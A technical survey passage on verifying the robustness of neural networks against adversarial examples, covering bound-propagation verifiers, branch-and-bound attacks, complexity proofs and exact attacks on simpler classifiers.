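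The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends, 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The lower line is valid for every allowed slope α, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* points out that several older verifiers differ only in how they set α. Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, and CROWN chooses a slope for each ReLU separately.

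The verifier applies these lines from the output backwards. It starts by writing the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs. It then replaces each output with its upper line if the weight is negative and its lower line if the weight is positive, so the result never exceeds the true margin. This gives a linear function of the last layer's inputs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the substitution layer by layer leaves a linear function of the pixels. Its lowest value over an L∞ region is its value at the original image minus the radius times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

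In the example, both ReLUs lower the margin, so both get upper lines:

P ≤ 0.628(x + 0.39) and Q ≤ 0.244(0.39 − x), so g ≥ 0.28 + 0.59x.

The lowest value is 0.05, at x = −0.39, so the lines settle the question without a split, whereas interval bounds needed one. Keeping x in the formula avoids combining worst cases that need different values of x, which is what loosens interval bounds. The bound of 0.05 is exact here, but only because the network has one input and one layer of ReLUs.

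The lines depend on l and u, which the verifier computes the same way. It treats each ReLU's input as if it were the network's output and passes bounds back from there, starting with the earliest layers. A large network requires many of these passes, but a GPU can run them in batches.

### Optimising the slopes

The calculation above did not use the lower line. Its slope α matters for another margin, h = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1. The true minimum of h is 0.1, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with the lower line αx gives h ≥ 0.1 + (α − 0.5)x, whose minimum is 0.1 − |α − 0.5|. This bound is −0.4 when α is 0 or 1, and 0.1 when α is 0.5.

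Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a program can adjust the slopes to raise the bound and stop at any point. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, the same kind of calculation used to train networks. According to the developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α-CROWN optimises the slopes for the margin and the slopes for the bounds l and u together.

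*A Convex Relaxation Barrier* proves that every method that relaxes each ReLU separately, including methods that work on the dual problem, is limited by the best such relaxation. In its experiments, computing that best relaxation exactly took more than 22 CPU-years, and the result was only slightly better than a fast approximation. Splitting gets past this limit because each case has its own relaxation.

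### Putting the splits into the bound

After the verifier splits on a ReLU, that ReLU is linear in each case and needs no relaxation. But the last step of the backward pass still minimises over the whole permitted region, including inputs that don't belong to the case. Splitting h at x = 0, for example, doesn't improve the bound. In the "on" case, h = 0.1 + x/2, and its minimum over −1 to 1 is −0.4, at x = −1, where the ReLU is off.

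β-CROWN corrects this with a penalty term. In the "on" case x is at least 0, so subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the margin, and a lower bound on the result is still a lower bound on h. The function becomes 0.1 + (0.5 − β)x, and β = 0.5 gives the exact answer, 0.1. In the "off" case the verifier adds βx instead. In a deep network, the split condition concerns a ReLU somewhere in the middle, and its penalty joins the calculation when the backward pass reaches that layer. The program then improves every β along with the slopes, with no linear program to solve. The verifier that combines these methods is called α,β-CROWN.

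A split also narrows what other ReLUs can do. In the example network at radius 0.39, consider the case where p is positive:

| What the bound takes into account | Lower bound on g |
|---|---|
| p is on, but x still ranges from −0.39 to 0.39 | 0.34 |
| The condition p ≥ 0 as well, through a penalty term | 0.40 |
| The new range of q as well, which is now always negative | 0.51 |

To get the last row, the verifier must recompute the bounds on q after the split. Doing this for every ReLU in every case would take too long. Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, is a faster way to get part of the benefit. It removes parts of the region that can't contain an adversarial example and tightens l and u for what remains. It works both when the verifier splits on ReLUs and when it splits the range of an input value. The developers told Kaulen and colleagues that it cut problem size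 and running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to show that a control system is stable. That is a different task from finding adversarial images.

### Learning from discarded cases

Cutting planes tighten the relaxation by adding inequalities that every real input satisfies. In the example network, the two ReLUs are never on together, so their 0/1 variables in the integer program satisfy a + b ≤ 1. Without this inequality, the relaxation at radius 0.39 permits a = b = 0.8 at x = −0.1.

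Useful inequalities are hard to find for a large network. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which derives them from the branch-and-bound search. When the verifier has discarded a case, the combination of on and off states that defined it can't contain an adversarial example. BICCOS turns this into an inequality that tightens the bounds in other cases. α,β-CROWN includes BICCOS.

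NeuralSAT uses discarded cases differently. It descends from the logic solvers that Reluplex drew on, and its central technique is conflict-driven clause learning. When a case fails, the solver identifies the combination of splits that caused the failure and records a rule against it. Here the rule would be "p and q are not both on". If a later case sets p to on, the rule sets q to off without a split or a bound calculation. NeuralSAT still needs approximate bounds to detect failures, so both tools gain from faster bounding. A cutting plane improves the bound on a case, whereas a learned rule removes cases before their bounds are computed.

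The order of the splits also matters. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls the choice of which ReLU to split next a key factor in efficiency, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the rule for choosing it as a separate component of the algorithm. But no order helps much when there are too many ReLUs to split. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that as the number of unstable ReLUs grows, each split simplifies the problem less, and that loose bounds make this worse. It uses constraints that link several ReLUs at once, so the verifier needs fewer splits.

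For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses Gurobi to solve the integer programming formulation from Tjeng and colleagues, with the bounds l and u computed by α-CROWN.

### One radius at a time

Like Reluplex, most of these verifiers return yes or no for a single radius. A typical task in the VNN-COMP competition, for instance, consists of one image, one radius and a time limit. Finding d* still requires running the verifier repeatedly in a binary search, as *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021) describes.

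The runs get harder as the search closes in on d*. In the example, the certificate at 0.39 and the adversarial example at x = −0.4 show that d* lies between 0.39 and 0.4, and four more halvings would narrow that gap to less than 0.001. At radius 0.39 the lowest margin is 0.05, so a bound that is too low by 0.01 still proves the result. At radius 0.399 the lowest margin is 0.005, so a bound with the same error fails and the verifier has to split further. A competition result at a fixed radius may therefore be a poor guide to how long the verifier would take to find d* for the same image.

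### GeoCert: growing a ball until it touches the boundary

Repeating these queries in the usual way also discards the work of earlier runs, as Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) point out in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*. Their algorithm, GeoCert, finds d* in one run. The activation patterns divide the input space into regions with flat sides, and Jordan and colleagues prove that neighbouring regions share whole sides. Except in degenerate cases, crossing a side switches exactly one ReLU on or off.

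GeoCert starts in the region that contains the original input and computes the distance to each of its sides. It keeps these sides in a list sorted by distance and repeatedly removes the nearest one. If that side is part of the decision boundary, its distance is d* and the search ends. If it leads to a new region, GeoCert adds that region's sides to the list.

In the example network, the starting region runs from −0.1 to 1, and the margin reaches zero inside it at x = 0.9. The list therefore holds the side at −0.1, at distance 0.1, and the decision boundary, at distance 0.9. GeoCert takes the side at −0.1 and enters the region where both ReLUs are off, which adds the side at −0.2 to the list. It then crosses that side into the region where q is on, where the margin reaches zero at −0.4. This boundary is now the nearest item on the list, so d* is 0.4. GeoCert never takes the boundary at 0.9,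 where the gradient attack ended up, from the list.

Every distance that GeoCert takes from the list is a certificate, since everything closer keeps the original label. The lower bound in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, and it is valid even if the user stops the program early. Jordan and colleagues speed up the search by using a limit on how quickly the margin can change. In the example the margin never changes by more than 5 per unit of x, and at −0.1 it is 1, so any adversarial example beyond that point is at least 0.2 further away. Adding this extra distance on each side raises the lower bounds from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4. On larger networks it also lets the search postpone regions where the classifier is far from changing its answer.

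Without the allowance, GeoCert must visit every region that comes within d* of the input, and it may have to solve a small optimisation problem for each ReLU in each region. Jordan and colleagues tested it on two networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with 128 images each. They compared it with integer programming and Fast-Lip, a quick incomplete method.

| Network and distance | Mean d* | Fast-Lip's lower bound | GeoCert (mean s) | Integer program (mean s) |
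|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ReLUs, L∞ | 0.191 | 0.136 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| 40 ReLUs, L∞ | 0.187 | 0.132 | 4.03 | 0.69 |
| 70 ReLUs, L2 | 1.555 | 1.289 | 4.79 | 4.03 |
| 40 ReLUs, L2 | 1.607 | 1.319 | 21.85 | 5.83 |

The two exact methods gave the same d*, and integer programming was faster every time. GeoCert took longer on the network with fewer ReLUs, probably because more regions lay close to the images.

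Jordan and colleagues claim that GeoCert has an advantage over the integer program when time is short. On a network with 60 ReLUs, neither method finished within five minutes, and GeoCert had the larger lower bound on every image. But they used the integer program to check only radii on a grid of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. On the five images whose results they list, the integer program's bound was 1 or 2, and GeoCert's was between that radius and the next one on the grid. A finer grid might have removed some or all of the difference.

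### BaB-Attack: searching without finishing the proof

For some images, attacks find no adversarial example at the chosen radius, but verifiers fail to prove that none exists. BaB-Attack, by Zhang and colleagues, uses branch-and-bound techniques to search for adversarial examples in these cases.

A verifier usually splits the case with the worst bound next. This produces a wide, shallow tree, which suits a proof because a proof has to cover every case. A concrete adversarial example corresponds to a case at the bottom of the tree, where every ReLU is settled, so BaB-Attack moves down the tree faster by splitting on several ReLUs at once. It bounds all the resulting cases on a GPU and keeps a limited number, chosen at random with a strong preference for the most negative bounds, which leave the most room for an adversarial example. It never keeps a case with a positive bound. After a few rounds,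 it passes the most promising cases to an integer-programming solver, whose problem is much smaller because many ReLUs are already settled.

BaB-Attack also uses failed gradient attacks to guide its search. It collects the inputs that came closest to changing the label and records which ReLUs were on for each. It then searches the neighbourhood of one of these inputs by letting some of its ReLU states change while holding the others fixed. It also uses the states that several of these inputs share to narrow the search from the top of the tree.

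Zhang and colleagues report that BaB-Attack is about ten times faster than attacking with an integer-programming solver. They tested it on hard images. According to Zhang's slides for the work, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, no verifier had proved these images robust, and both 500 restarts of a 1,000-step gradient attack and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, had failed on them. The group has since built BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN.

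With backtracking, the search would eventually visit every case and become an exact method. Zhang and colleagues left backtracking out because it would often take an infeasible amount of time and memory. Without it, a failed run does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

### Two proposals from 2026

An Ising machine is a physical device that settles into low-energy arrangements of many two-valued units, called spins, so it can search for good solutions to problems whose unknowns are all 0 or 1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at a quantum-technology company, rewrite verification as a problem of this kind in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*. Their abstract reports speedups of up to 13 times and half as many binary variables on MNIST, but neither figure comes from a run on an Ising machine.

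The optical machine itself was tested on a small network for Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. With ReLUs, it found the same number of vulnerable samples as Gurobi at every radius. It took 2.5 to 12 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for Gurobi on the ordinary integer program. When a smooth function replaced the ReLU, it missed one of 53 vulnerable samples at one radius. Such a machine finds good solutions but doesn't prove that no better one exists, so a certificate also requires a conventional solver.

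The speedup was measured on a network with four inputs and 24 ReLUs that detects forged banknotes. One program proposes activation patterns, and a linear program checks whether any permitted input produces them. If none does, the method adds a rule that excludes the pattern and many others like it. With Gurobi proposing the patterns in place of the Ising machine, the new rules made the process 13 times faster than an older kind of rule. Each new rule excludes many patterns because the network has only four inputs. At most five ReLU states are then enough to prove that a pattern is impossible, so one rule excludes at least 524,288 of the 16.8 million patterns. For an MNIST image, which has 784 inputs, the limit is 785 states, which is no restriction for a network with fewer ReLUs.

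Li and colleagues reduce the number of binary variables for the MNIST network, which has 96 ReLUs, from 192 to 96. Their baseline uses two binary variables per ReLU, but MIPVerify's formulation already used one.

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the usual design for images, in which early layers extract features and later layers classify them. It applies Reluplex only to the later, fully connected layers. The solver looks for a change to the features that alters the label, and a separate procedure works backwards to an image that might produce the changed features. The paper tests this on one MNIST network with, by its count, more than 4,000 ReLUs, though the solver handles only part of the network. For a sample image of a 6, the solver proved that no feature change of up to 0.2 alters the label and found one within 0.3 that does.

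These distances apply to features, so they do not give d* for the image. A small change to the pixels could move the features by more than 0.2, and the changed features might not correspond to any valid image. At a max-pooling layer, the backward procedure can lower values to match a target but never raises them, so the reconstructed image may not have the features that the solver found. Xu and colleagues report that the network misclassified all the images they generated for testing, so Conv-Reluplex works as an attack on that network, but it is not exact.

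## What is proved about the cost of finding the optimum

Good bounds let an exact method discard most of its cases on some networks. But complexity theory implies that no algorithm, present or future, can be fast on every ReLU network, unless a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe turns out to be false. Fast exact attacks do exist for some simpler classifiers, such as single decision trees.

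### NP and coNP

Complexity classes sort yes-or-no questions. The question here is whether a given network has an adversarial example within distance ε of a given input. A program that computed d* could answer this question by comparing d* with ε, so finding d* is at least as hard as answering it.

A question is in the class P if some algorithm answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. The question of whether an adversarial example exists within distance ε is in NP because the example itself is the proof, which a program can check by running the network on it and measuring the distance. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. The question of whether a network is robust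 within ε is in coNP because an adversarial example proves that the answer is no.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The hardest problems in coNP are coNP-complete. If P and NP differ, as conjectured, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Finding an adversarial example within a given radius is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. An exact attack has to find an example and prove that nothing is closer. The example is the same size as the image, but the proof may be a branch-and-bound tree with exponentially many cases. If robust networks always had short proofs of robustness, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most researchers doubt.

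### How a classifier can encode a logic puzzle

To prove a problem NP-hard, it is enough to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. The usual choice here is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". An example is

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C).

Making A true and the other two false satisfies both clauses. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try.

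The network below recasts a construction from *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) as an attack. It has one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The original input is ½ in every coordinate, and the permitted L∞ change is ½, so the attacker can reach every valid input.

One ReLU computes each clause. For "A or B or C" it is ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 when all three inputs are 0 and 0 when any of them is 1. The flat part of the ReLU is essential because it makes two or three true variables give the same output as one. A negated variable enters as 1 − a instead of a, so the other clause becomes ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

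An attacker could cheat with fractions. At a = b = ½ and c = 0, both clause ReLUs output 0, although A and B are neither true nor false. The network therefore adds a penalty for each input, equal to its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. Two ReLUs compute it:

½ − ReLU(½ − a) − ReLU(a − ½).

The margin of the current label over its rival is the sum of all the penalties and all the clause outputs.

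| Input (a, b, c) | Penalties | A or B or C | not A or not B or C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½), the original | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No term in the margin can be negative, so the margin is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A tie counts as a successful attack here, so the adversarial examples are exactly the satisfying assignments.

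The construction also works if the rival label has to score strictly higher. When no assignment satisfies the formula, rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 always leaves some clause with no true literal. The unrounded inputs can lower that clause's output only by being fractional, and each unit of reduction adds at least one unit of penalty. The margin is therefore at least 1 for every input, and subtracting ½ from it separates unsatisfiable formulas from satisfiable ones.

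A program can convert a 3SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs in polynomial time. So a polynomial-time exact attack would solve 3SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

### The 2017 proof and its repairs

Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness claim as an appendix to the Reluplex paper, for any question that sets linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Their clause formula was the same as above, but they handled fractions differently. For each input x they computed

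max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They took this to hold only when x was within ε of 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that the test passes for every x between 0 and 1. This undermines the proof, because if every input is ½, all the fraction tests pass and the literals in every clause add up to 1.5, so the network would accept every formula, including unsatisfiable ones. Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with one that gives zero only at 0 and 1, which is the penalty used above. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired the proof differently in an extended version of their paper.

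The extended version left another gap, in its argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the short proof, but an input made of real numbers might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange, who questioned this argument but not the theorem, instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. This works because linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a given pattern contains a solution. A standard result about linear programs then shows that whenever a solution exists, one with a short description does too, so the original argument also works.

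They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It remains hard when each ReLU is limited to two inputs, and when weights and biases are limited to three values: zero, any one negative number and any one positive number.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output for any region of inputs that contains a ball, however small, so shrinking the permitted region doesn't make the problem easy.

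Finding the optimum is easier when the network has few inputs. A single layer of 300 ReLUs with five inputs can divide the input space into at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, so most of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns never occur. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows polynomially with the number of ReLUs, with the number of inputs as the exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that enumerating regions is essentially optimal in how its running time scales with the number of inputs. This enumeration is infeasible for an MNIST image, which has 784 inputs.

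### The theorem for attacks proper

A theorem about general linear conditions doesn't prove that finding adversarial examples is hard, because a special case of a hard problem can be easy. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given radius of an input is NP-complete for every Lp distance, whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. Certifying that an input has no such example is therefore coNP-complete.

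They assume that all inputs use the same number of bits, as in any image format, so an adversarial image is automatically a short proof. Their network doesn't penalise fractions. It rounds them, reading any value above ½ as true and any other value as false. Two ReLUs are enough for a rounding step:

(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ)) / μ

is 0 when x is at most 0 and 1 when x is at least μ. If μ is the smallest possible gap between two inputs, no input falls on the slope in between. The classifier gives one label to the original input and to every input whose rounded values violate the formula, and the other label to the rest.

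The proof works for all the distances because of rounding. The corners of the cube, where every value is 0 or 1, lie outside an L2 ball of radius ½ around its centre. But points near the centre round to the same assignments, so the attacker never has to reach a corner. Marro and Lombardi also prove that the attack problem stays in NP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, so in this classification ReLU networks are already as hard to attack as any practical classifier.

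### Approximating the distance

Many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that come within a guaranteed factor of the optimum. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves a limit on how small that factor can be for the minimum L1 distance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio d*/r of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every ReLU network with n neurons, where d* is the minimum distance and r is the distance the algorithm certifies. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the paper's abstract gives the factor as 0.99 ln n. For a network with 4,804 neurons, ln n is about 8.5.

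The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. The network has one input per set, and all inputs are 0 in the original example. Raising an input to 1 selects that set and adds 1 to the L1 distance, and the label changes only when the selected sets cover every element. The minimum distance therefore matches the size of the smallest cover. With d sets, an input counts as selected once it exceeds 1 − 1/d, so fractional inputs reduce the distance by at most a fraction 1/d. Known limits on approximating set cover then apply to approximating the minimum distance. The argument depends on L1, because under L∞ raising every input to 1 gives the same distance as raising one.

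Under a stronger assumption, that 3SAT requires truly exponential time, even this rough approximation needs time exponential in some power of n.

In the proof, n is the number of elements to cover, and the network needs additional neurons for the sets and for computing maxima and minima. The unavoidable factor is still logarithmic in the total number of neurons, but the constant in front of the logarithm may be smaller than the stated 1.

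The 3SAT network above already gives a stronger result in one sense. Its minimum L∞ distance is ½ if the formula has a solution, and otherwise it has no valid adversarial example, so an algorithm with any finite approximation ratio would solve 3SAT. The set-cover network shows that approximation can be hard even when an adversarial example always exists. Raising every input to 1 always changes the label, but it is still hard to estimate the smallest change that does so.

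These limits apply to guarantees that hold for all networks. On the MNIST classifiers mentioned earlier, the ratio under L∞ was at most about 5, although nothing guaranteed this in advance.

### Choosing robust parameters

An attacker looks for one input that changes the label, while someone training a robust network looks for parameters such that no input in the permitted region changes it. Marro and Lombardi study a yes-or-no version of the training problem for a single input. They prove that deciding whether at least one of the parameter settings allowed by a given rule keeps the label constant throughout the region is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

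Σ₂ᴾ contains questions such as whether a player has a move that wins against every reply by the opponent. A problem is in the class if an NP-style search could solve it using a device that answers any NP question instantly. An instant exact attack would be such a device, so the result means that even having one would not make robust parameters easy to find, provided that NP and Σ₂ᴾ differ, which is a standard conjecture.

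The proof uses a formula with two groups of variables. The parameters set the values of the first group, and the input sets the values of the second. The attacker succeeds if the input makes the formula true, so the parameters are robust if the formula stays false for every choice of values for the second group.

The theorem depends heavily on which parameters are allowed. A network whose weights are all zero gives every input the same label, so it is perfectly robust but useless. The proof prevents this trivial solution by limiting each parameter to 0 or 1. Ordinary training allows almost any weights and relies on accuracy to exclude useless networks, so the theorem covers a general version of robust training and is less informative about the version used in practice.

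Marro and Lombardi present the gap between the two classes as a reason why new defences keep failing. They support this by analogy with logical formulas, since those with two alternating layers of choice are much harder to solve in practice than 3SAT formulas. The analogy makes the explanation plausible, but they didn't test it on actual defences. The theorem also covers only training. With Counter-Attack, a check they describe for use at prediction time, the defender has the advantage instead.

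*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that verification can become harder when a network's weights are known only to within small intervals. Verifying a network that has exact weights and no nonlinear functions is a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve. With uncertain weights, the same problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The polynomials arise because unknown weights in one layer multiply unknown weights in the next. The class ∃ℝ includes all of NP and is probably larger. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if the intervals narrow polynomially as the network grows.

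### What worst-case results leave open

Because the problem is NP-complete, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it for every network unless P = NP. This doesn't imply that the problem is hard for any particular trained network, and the proofs use networks built to encode logic problems, which no one would train in practice.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives a hardness result for networks with randomly perturbed parameters, and argues that the hardness does not depend on precisely chosen weights. But these networks are constructed to be hard and then perturbed, so they still differ from a network trained to recognise digits.

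The number of unstable ReLUs is the best practical guide to how long an exact method takes. If k ReLUs are unstable within the permitted region, the method solves at most 2ᵏ linear programs, each in polynomial time. With 20 unstable ReLUs, that is at most about a million linear programs, whether the network has a hundred ReLUs or a hundred thousand. Sälzer and Lange state the corresponding theorem that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

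In the 3SAT network every ReLU is unstable, because the permitted region covers all valid inputs. Tjeng and colleagues tested MIPVerify on an MNIST network with 121 unstable ReLUs, which allow up to 2.7 × 10³⁶ cases, yet the solver rarely had to branch. The number of unstable ReLUs therefore limits how many cases the solver could have to check, and the quality of the bounds determines how many of those it does check.

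*Parameterized Hardness* recommends training methods that make verification efficient, or special architectures such as input-convex networks, whose output is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the input. For a two-label classifier with a convex score, the inputs that score zero or less form a convex set, so the one nearest to a positive-scoring input can usually be found quickly. Convexity does not make the search easier in the opposite direction, from a negative score to a positive one.

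### Decision trees and their ensembles

At each step, a decision tree compares one input value with a threshold, and the leaf it reaches gives the label. Each leaf therefore covers a box of inputs. To find the closest point in a box, an exact attack moves each input value that lies outside its interval to the nearest end of that interval. It does this for every leaf with a different label and keeps the closest result. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen et al., 2019) shows that one pass through the tree is enough, so the time grows linearly with the tree's size.

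For example, suppose the input is (0.5, 0.5) and two leaves have a different label from it. The first leaf requires x₁ < 0.7 and x₂ ≥ 0.8, and its closest point is (0.5, 0.8), at distance 0.3 under L1, L2 and L∞. The second requires x₁ ≥ 0.7 and x₂ ≤ 0.3, and its closest point is (0.7, 0.3), at distance 0.2 under L∞, 0.28 under L2 and 0.4 under L1. The nearest adversarial example is therefore (0.7, 0.3) under L∞ and L2, but (0.5, 0.8) under L1.

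Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, which makes the problem NP-complete again. A small tree can check one clause of a 3SAT formula by comparing each of its three variables with ½ and returning 1 if the clause holds. The sum of the trees' outputs can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all. Fractional inputs need no special treatment because the comparisons effectively round them to 0 or 1.

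*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) computes optimal attacks on tree ensembles with an integer program. The program has a 0/1 variable for each threshold test and a variable for each leaf. The constraints require each tree to select exactly one leaf, the tests to agree with the selected leaves, and tests on the same input value to be consistent, since a value of at least 0.7 is also at least 0.5. Another constraint requires the total output to change the label, and the objective computes the distance from the interval in which each input value ends up. Unlike the integer programs for ReLU networks, this one doesn't need bounds l and u for quantities inside the model. Its worst-case time is still exponential.

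Chen and colleagues represent a tree ensemble as a graph in which each leaf is a node and an edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a set of these boxes overlaps, all of them share a common point, so for any set of mutually connected leaves, one per tree, some input reaches all of them. With few input values, this leads to a polynomial-time algorithm, much as enumeration does for small ReLU networks.

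### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. To reach a different label, the attacker has to get at least as close to some training point z with that label as to every training point with the current label. Under L2 distance, the boundary between the inputs closer to z and those closer to another point is flat, so being closer to z is a linear condition. Finding the nearest such input for each z is therefore a convex quadratic program, which a solver can solve in polynomial time. An exact attack solves one program for every training point with a different label and keeps the shortest distance.

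Suppose the input is (0, 0), the training points with its label are (0, 0) and (1.5, −0.5), and the only point with another label is z = (2, 0). The point halfway to z, (1, 0), keeps the input's label because it is closer to (1.5, −0.5) than to z. Moving straight towards z changes the label at (1.5, 0). The quadratic program finds (1, 0.5), which is equally far from all three training points, and gives d* = 1.118.

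Each linear condition alone also gives a lower bound on the distance to z's region. In the example, these bounds are 1 and 1.06. If the larger bound for some z exceeds the best distance found so far, the attack can skip the program for that z.

Classifiers that take a vote among the k nearest examples are harder to attack exactly. Each possible set of k neighbours defines a region, and with 10,000 training points and k = 5 there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such sets. For any fixed k, the number of regions is polynomial in the size of the training set, but it quickly becomes too large to search without good pruning.

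### Quadratic classifiers and semidefinite relaxations

A degree-2 polynomial classifier computes its score from the input values, their squares and their pairwise products. Whether an exact attack on it is easy depends on how distance is measured.

Under L2, it is easy. Take the margin m = 4 − u² − 4v², which is positive inside an ellipse, and start at u = 1, v = 0. The gradient there points straight along u, so an attack that follows it reaches a tie at (2, 0), a distance of 1. The closest adversarial example is at u = 4/3, v = 0.745, a distance of 0.816. The proof takes one line. Any adversarial example has m ≤ 0, so adding m/4 to its squared distance can only lower it, and

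(u − 1)² + v² + m/4 = ¾(u − 4/3)² + 2/3,

which is never below 2/3, the square of 0.816.

The algorithm searches for the number that multiplies m, here ¼. The S-lemma, a classical result, guarantees that for a single quadratic condition, some multiplier gives a bound equal to the true minimum. Finding it takes a matrix decomposition, whose running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs, followed by a search over a single number. The guarantee applies only when the distance is minimized without limits on the pixel values. Those limits add conditions, and the bound can then fall below the true minimum.

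Under L∞, an exact attack on a quadratic classifier is NP-hard, because a quadratic function can count the connections between two groups of points in a network, and choosing the groups to maximise that count is a known NP-hard problem called Max-Cut. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) therefore solve an approximate version in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*. According to Marro and Lombardi's summary, the polynomial-time algorithm either proves the classifier robust or finds an adversarial example. But under L∞, the example may lie beyond the radius being tested, by a factor that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of inputs.

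The method uses a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces each product of two unknowns with a new unknown and arranges these in a matrix. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of actual products is. The resulting problem is convex, and when it minimises the squared L2 distance, its optimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. If the optimal matrix consists of the pairwise products of a single list of numbers, the relaxation is tight and that list contains the closest adversarial example. For a single quadratic condition under L2, the bound is always tight by the S-lemma.

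ReLU networks fit the same framework, because y = max(0, z) is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. With one such product condition per ReLU, the S-lemma no longer applies. The relaxation may be tight for a particular image, and the optimal matrix shows whether it is, but it can't be tight for every network unless P = NP. Solving it also takes a lot of computation. For an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, the matrix would have 5,589 rows and more than 15 million distinct entries.

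## Experiments that measured the true minimum distance

Given the hardness proofs, a heuristic attack could miss the closest adversarial example by a wide margin on some networks, but researchers have to measure how often this happens on networks that people train. On a small enough network, they can compute the true minimum distance d* for an image and compare it with the distance that a heuristic attack found. The comparison also helps to judge defences. If a defence makes an attack return more distant examples, either the nearest examples have moved away or the attack has become worse at finding them, and researchers need d* to distinguish the two.

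### 360 searches on a small MNIST network

Carlini and colleagues trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 ReLUs and about 20,000 weights, which reached 97 percent accuracy. They then trained a second network of the same design on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. They picked ten test images arbitrarily and, for each one, searched for the closest adversarial example that the network would assign to each of the nine other labels. They did this for both networks and two distances, L∞ and L1, for a total of four sets of 90 searches.

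Each search started from an example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. This attack uses gradients to minimise the distance plus a constant times a penalty, where the penalty is the amount by which the target label's logit falls short of the highest other logit. Reluplex then narrowed the range for d* to 0.001. The results for the searches that finished were:

| Network and distance | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Mean improvement per search |
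|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

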